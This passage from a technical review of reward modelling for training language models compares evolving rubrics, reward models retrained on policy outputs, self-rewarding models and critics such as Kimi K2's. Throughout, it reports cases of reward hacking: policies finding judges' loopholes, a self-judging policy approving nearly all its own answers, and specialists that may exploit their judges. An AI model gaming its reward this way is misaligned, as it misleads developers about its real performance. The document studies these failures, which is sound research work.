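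### Rival methods under one pipeline

The two competing methods with changing rubrics, one developed by Shao and colleagues and the other by Jia and colleagues, both made the roleplay policy worse, although their developers had reported gains.

Whether the four rivals left the policy worse at roleplay than it was before training depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all four slightly above the untrained policy. GPT-5.6-Terra scored them all below it, two of them by 0.2 points or less, and GLM-5.2 scored them 3.2 to 4.4 points below it. The increase in repetition suggests that something did get worse, but the size of the decline is uncertain. EvoRS came first with every judge.

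The retest also changed the methods considerably. DR Tulu's rubrics draw on search results, which roleplay doesn't provide. This information mattered in the original experiments. When Shao and colleagues trained with one general rubric and no search-based criteria, the policy improved on one benchmark from 73.4 to 80.6 but got worse on the other three. The rival policies in the roleplay experiment showed similarly uneven changes. Tian and colleagues got a poor result when they used the method on video scripts, which also suggests that it may transfer badly to creative work.

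The retest ran the Open Rubric System with a judge about one-ninth the size of the original, and the description of the retest doesn't mention the refined guideline or the program's checks. Jia and colleagues reported a gain over a scalar reward model, which doesn't establish that the method would improve every untrained policy.

Other evolving rubrics have done better on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues compared several methods in the same pipeline, with three training runs each. On WritingBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 66.5 with fixed rubrics, 69.1 with EvoRubric and 69.8 with AMARIS, which keeps a memory of past rubric revisions. On RoleBench, which measures how closely a roleplay reply matches a reference text, the scores were 50.7, 53.1 and 53.5, in the same order. The results table doesn't include the untrained policy, and text overlap might miss the repetition that built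 up in CoSER's long conversations. Still, given these results, changing only the criteria probably isn't harmful in general for writing or roleplay.

The roleplay retest also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that varied rewards alone aren't enough. DR Tulu's method produced more than twice the reward variance of EvoRS within each group of answers (0.0137 compared with 0.0063), but its policy scored 6 points lower.

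### The cost of revising the reward

In the writing experiment, an average training step took 511 seconds with one fixed rubric, 664 with fixed rubrics for each query, 718 with DR Tulu's method, 802 with EvoRS and 1,037 with the Open Rubric System. EvoRS's designer runs for about four minutes once every five steps, which averages about 49 seconds per step. Most of EvoRS's extra time presumably goes on the additional scoring that the revisions require. A full run of 120 steps takes about 27 hours with EvoRS on eight A800 processors, compared with 17 for the single fixed rubric. The fees for using GPT-5.4 are additional.

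All the methods trained the policy for the same number of steps, but EvoRS took longer. In that time, a policy could have trained with a fixed rubric for over 50% more steps. The extra training might have made its answers worse, though, because its hack rate was already nearly twice that of the untrained policy.

Li and colleagues suggest that revising the reward when evidence of failure builds up, rather than every five steps, might reduce the cost. An experiment by Chen and colleagues, who developed RACE, illustrates the weakness of a fixed timetable. They had one model alternate between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics, in phases of fixed length. The share of answer groups in which every answer got the same score stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. Over the second half of training, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose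 by only 0.2 points. EvoRS can at least leave the reward unchanged at a review, but it can't bring the next review forward if the policy finds a loophole one step after the previous one.

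## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs

Evolving rubrics and EvoRS change the criteria a judge uses or how a program combines its scores, but not the judge's weights. A judge that can't distinguish a real legal deadline from an invented one will still get it wrong after somebody adds a criterion about deadlines. Developers can instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that it learns from the kinds of answer it now has to score.

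### Weekly human labels

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes collecting new samples during training and periodically retraining the reward model on them. Anthropic did something similar with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, updating its reward models and policies about once a week (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and then trained new policies against those, keeping the reward model fixed during each run.

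Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models on the policy's new outputs because the models were least reliable at high scores. The gap between two scores predicts how often people should prefer the higher-scoring answer, and these predictions became less accurate as both scores rose. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since the early models had rarely written answers that good.

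They also split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one reward model, the other gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. This test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same collection of answers and would have had the same gaps.

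New labels showed that the later answers were harder to judge. The final reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time when the original models had written both answers, but only 67% when the weekly policies had written them. A reward model's accuracy on old answers can therefore overstate its accuracy on the answers it will score next.

To test whether the fresh data led to better policies, the researchers trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original data. The other used equal parts of original data, answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and answers from the weekly policies. They then trained a policy against each with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence because people judged the results and both reward models had the same amount of data. But each reward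 model stayed fixed while its policy trained, so the experiment supports using newer data but doesn't show that the reward has to change during a run. EvoRS's final reward system, by contrast, worked poorly in roleplay when it was frozen and used from the start.

More labels don't help if crowdworkers are asked the wrong question. In an earlier stage of the project, policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. To explore harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation then continued from that answer. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a tactful reply to a difficult request. They partly fixed this by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and proposed asking crowdworkers for the best answer instead.

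### Labels without people

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated human labelling as effective but expensive and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) offers a cheaper method for open-source developers. They train a preference model on public datasets and use it in place of people to compare the policy's new answers. This keeps supplying fresh comparisons, but they include any mistakes the preference model learned from the older data.

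Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, retrain the reward model without new human labels. They first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. The policy then writes ten answers to each instruction, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, Lang and colleagues treat its highest-scoring member as the preferred answer and a random answer from outside the group as the rejected one. They add these pairs to the human data, retrain the reward model, and train a new policy against it.

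They compared several ways of labelling the new pairs. The accuracy column shows how often the labels agreed with a simulated human annotator, and the win rates are against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions:

| Source of the new labels | Label accuracy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 46.8 |
| The policy compares two answers | 52 | 46.0 |
| The old reward model compares two answers | 56 | 48.9 |
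| Largest group, for every instruction | 55 | 48.7 |
| Largest group, only when it holds at least half the answers | 59 | 50.2 |

Even the best labels were only 9 points better than guessing. In a separate experiment with human preference data and human graders, the win rate was 55.1% without retraining and 57.4% with it, a difference of about 19 instructions. Some of that difference could be luck, and the figures without retraining come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

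The filter also discards many of the queries that most need a learned judge. It keeps "why is the sky blue" because answers to that question tend to agree, but it drops a request for five words about one's day, where good answers can differ. Ten good condolence letters might all say different things, and the filter would discard them too. The method may also train the reward model to favour longer answers, since the preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449.

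### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

A policy may find a reward model's mistakes by chance during training and learn to exploit them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for these mistakes deliberately with REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards answers the reward model misjudges.

To find bad answers with high scores, they train a model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, REFORM takes this model's most likely next tokens and chooses

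$$v^\star = \arg\max_{v \in V_k}\big[\,r(x, y_{<t}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big],$$

where $V_k$ is the set of likely tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $r$ is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer, $\pi^-$ is the model trained on reversed preferences, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search favours fluent text. The opposite search starts from a model trained on the normal preferences and looks for good answers with low scores.

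Pathmanathan and Huang apply both searches to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence the model most. The reward model makes a mistake if it scores a new bad answer above the pair's original good answer, or a new good answer below the original bad one. They add these cases to the training data in the correct order, which enlarges the dataset by about 10%, and retrain the reward model.

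They tested the retrained model on two safety datasets by making test answers wordier, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. These changes generally reduced its accuracy less than the original model's, though it did slightly worse with capitals. Its accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, which is three and nine more errors on the 512 test pairs in each. Policies trained with the new reward model were slightly less harmful according to Gemini.

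REFORM doesn't label the new answers. It assumes that an answer is good because a model trained on good answers wrote it. If that model makes a mistake, the reward model's low score may be correct, and retraining would then teach the reward model an error. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often the answers had the intended quality, and suggest that people could label them in practice. REFORM also runs before the policy trains, so like RubricArmor it has to predict what a policy will exploit.

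### A policy that judges itself

If the policy also serves as the reward model, every update changes both. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, score them itself, and learn from pairs of high- and low-scoring answers through DPO. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and it had also become better at scoring answers.

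The model learned only from comparisons between answers, so its judging improved as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model compares its own judgements and learns from the better ones. This brought the judgements of Llama-3-8B-Instruct closer to those of people and GPT-4. The method also needed a length control to keep answers from growing much too long. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning instead of whole answers.

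Comparing judgements adds no outside information. If a model treats an invented deadline as real, it can make the same mistake when it writes a response, when it judges that response, and when it evaluates the judgement.

### Training one model to answer and to judge

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside labels in the training. It trains a single model on mathematics and code that a program can check, on existing preference data, and on open-ended instructions for which the model scores its own answers. EvoRubric also shares weights between two roles, but it uses a frozen judge to score answers, which URPO does not.

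For preference data, the model scores $N$ answers whose correct order is known. The reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the pairs in the right order, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order, and divides by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is higher for better answers. Suppose the second of three answers is the best, the first is mediocre and the third is very bad. Scores of 7, 8 and 1 get a reward of 1, while scores of 1, 8 and 7 get 1/3 because they put one of the three pairs in the wrong order. DeepSeek-GRM's reward is the same for both sets of scores, although GRPO also uses the scores of the answers that aren't the best.

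For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on preferences and checkable problems. After that, it also writes eight answers to each open-ended instruction, scores all eight in one prompt, and uses the scores as rewards in GRPO.

Lu and colleagues compared this with GRPO against a separate generative reward model, trained on the preference data and then frozen. GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval answers, and the mathematics score is an average over several benchmarks:

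| Starting model | Frozen judge, AlpacaEval | URPO, AlpacaEval | Frozen judge, mathematics | URPO, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval with all four starting models. Its advantage in mathematics is clear only in the first row. With the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, training was unstable and performance collapsed, so the researchers switched to a version that other developers had already trained on reasoning.

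It is harder to tell why URPO did better on AlpacaEval. Its judge improves during training, but its policy also learns directly from the preference data, unlike the policy in the other runs. Scoring the answers with a copy of the model frozen after the first 100 steps would separate the two effects.

Lu and colleagues also report that URPO produces a better judge than the separate reward model, with 85.15 on RewardBench compared with 83.55. But the 85.15 comes from a version that never trained on open-ended instructions:

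| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.22 | 41.61 |
| Preferences only (the separate reward model) | 83.55 | – |
| Checkable problems and open-ended instructions | 62.39 | – |
| Preferences and open-ended instructions | 84.70 | 43.11 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 85.15 | 31.43 |
| All three in equal amounts | – | 44.84 |

The version that scored 85.15 was therefore worse at open-ended requests than the untrained model. The paper gives no RewardBench score for the version that did best on AlpacaEval. The results do show that outside preferences matter, because the judge reached only 62.39 without them, and guessing would score about 50.

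The preference data also stayed the same throughout. URPO updates the judge while the policy trains, but it has no outside labels for checking the judge's verdicts on the policy's latest answers.

### Kimi K2's critic

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, gets some outside information about its latest answers from tasks that a program can check. K2 writes the answers and judges them as a critic. The critic first learns from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compares pairs of answers to general queries, using rubrics that cover the assistant's core values, known forms of reward hacking, and particular kinds of instruction.

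At the same time, K2 keeps answering checkable problems, and the developers use the results to update the critic. If K2 writes eight solutions to a problem and a program finds that three are correct, the critic can learn to recognise the other five as wrong. Because the current policy wrote them, these examples include its newest kinds of plausible mistakes. The developers hope this also makes the critic better at judging answers no program can check, such as research reports.

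Some of what a critic learns from marking mathematics should transfer to other tasks. A critic that has learned to recompute a total, for example, may catch a wrong amount in a letter to a landlord. It is less clear why this training would help it recognise a cold condolence letter.

In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The ranking reflects the whole model, including its pretraining, so we can't tell from it how much the updated critic contributed.

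In the URPO experiments, adding checkable problems to preference data raised the judge's score on Chat Hard from 63.8 to 73.7, which is some indirect evidence of transfer. However, its score on RewardBench's reasoning category fell from 86.8 to 84.9, although training on mathematics and code should help most there. Adding open-ended instructions instead of checkable problems raised the Chat Hard score to 71.7, so much of the gain may have come from something else.

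Adding checkable problems to the other two kinds of data raised the policy's AlpacaEval score from 43.11 to 44.84. But learning mathematics and code can improve a model's answers without making it a better judge. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a policy on the same data, update the critic in only one run, and have people compare the two policies' answers to open-ended requests.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also moves judging into the policy. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy judges answers using rubrics instead of a scalar reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and answer together. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but the description includes no comparison with a separate or frozen judge.

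DeepSeek applies this method to specialist models for different domains. The final model then learns to imitate more than ten of these specialists on its own outputs. If a specialist has learned to exploit its judge, the final model could copy that behavior without receiving a reward for it.

### Keeping the reward model fixed

A reward model needs less retraining if it has already learned from a wide range of policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a scalar model that learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart and to measure how much the policies differ. Those differences serve as the reward. The paper reports that small POLAR models judged preferences more accurately than larger reward models and gave useful rewards on unfamiliar kinds of task. These results make a fixed reward model more plausible, but they don't show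 how long one would stay accurate as a policy learned to exploit it.

Developers can also limit how long the policy trains against a reward it could exploit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model that uses public data and no new human annotation. The recipe has eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, then mathematics and code. Training against a preference reward on open-ended requests comes last because the researchers consider reward hacking a real risk there. DeepSeek-R1's developers used preference rewards only near the end of training for a similar reason.

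They care more about how easily a policy can exploit a judge than about whether the reward comes from one. They train instruction following fairly early, even though a language model with rubrics grades it, and saw no serious hacking there. They think the policy had little to gain from exploiting the judge because it could already meet most of the judge's criteria.

The last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer trained from the same base model, still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%. Of three search benchmarks measured just before and after the stage, two barely changed and one fell from 54.0 to 51.4. The gains are useful, and the search results show little sign of forgetting. But a policy that refused to write essays outranked DeepSeek-R1 on Arena-Hard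 v2, so the win rates alone don't rule out reward hacking.

### Risks of a changing reward model

A reward model that learns without outside labels can become more lenient without anyone noticing. In Zhou's experiment, a model learning from its own verdicts accepted more and more of its answers, though the share of correct answers hardly changed. Soft-SVeRL's policy learned to approve almost everything it wrote until the researchers added labelled judgements.

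GRPO removes the simplest form of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. If the judge adds one point to every answer in a group because the policy's style is familiar, the advantages don't change. Mistakes that the model makes both as writer and as judge do more damage, because GRPO can't correct them.

Retraining can also make a reward model less accurate on older data. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the policy's answers was much less accurate on an existing dataset than one trained on an equal mixture of both. This supports Bai and colleagues' decision to keep the old comparisons. In a shared model, training for one role can also damage the other. URPO's AlpacaEval score fell by 10 points when the model was trained on judging and checkable problems but not on open-ended instructions.

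The policy's answers also become less varied during training, so each new round of data covers a narrower range. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting labels on answers from several versions of the policy at once.

Finally, retraining can change what a score means. Because Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, a retrained reward model might give every answer 10 points more than the old one did. This makes no difference to GRPO if the same version scores every answer in a group. But if the old version gives two answers in a group 2 and 3, and the new version gives two others that are just as good 12 and 13, GRPO will push the policy towards the second pair only because the reward model changed.

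A rising reward curve is also hard to interpret if the reward model changed during training. To compare answers from different stages of their project, Bai and colleagues scored them all with the final reward model. This puts the scores on one scale, but any errors in the final model affect the whole comparison. In the same project, crowdworkers' preferences between policies didn't match the reward models' predictions.
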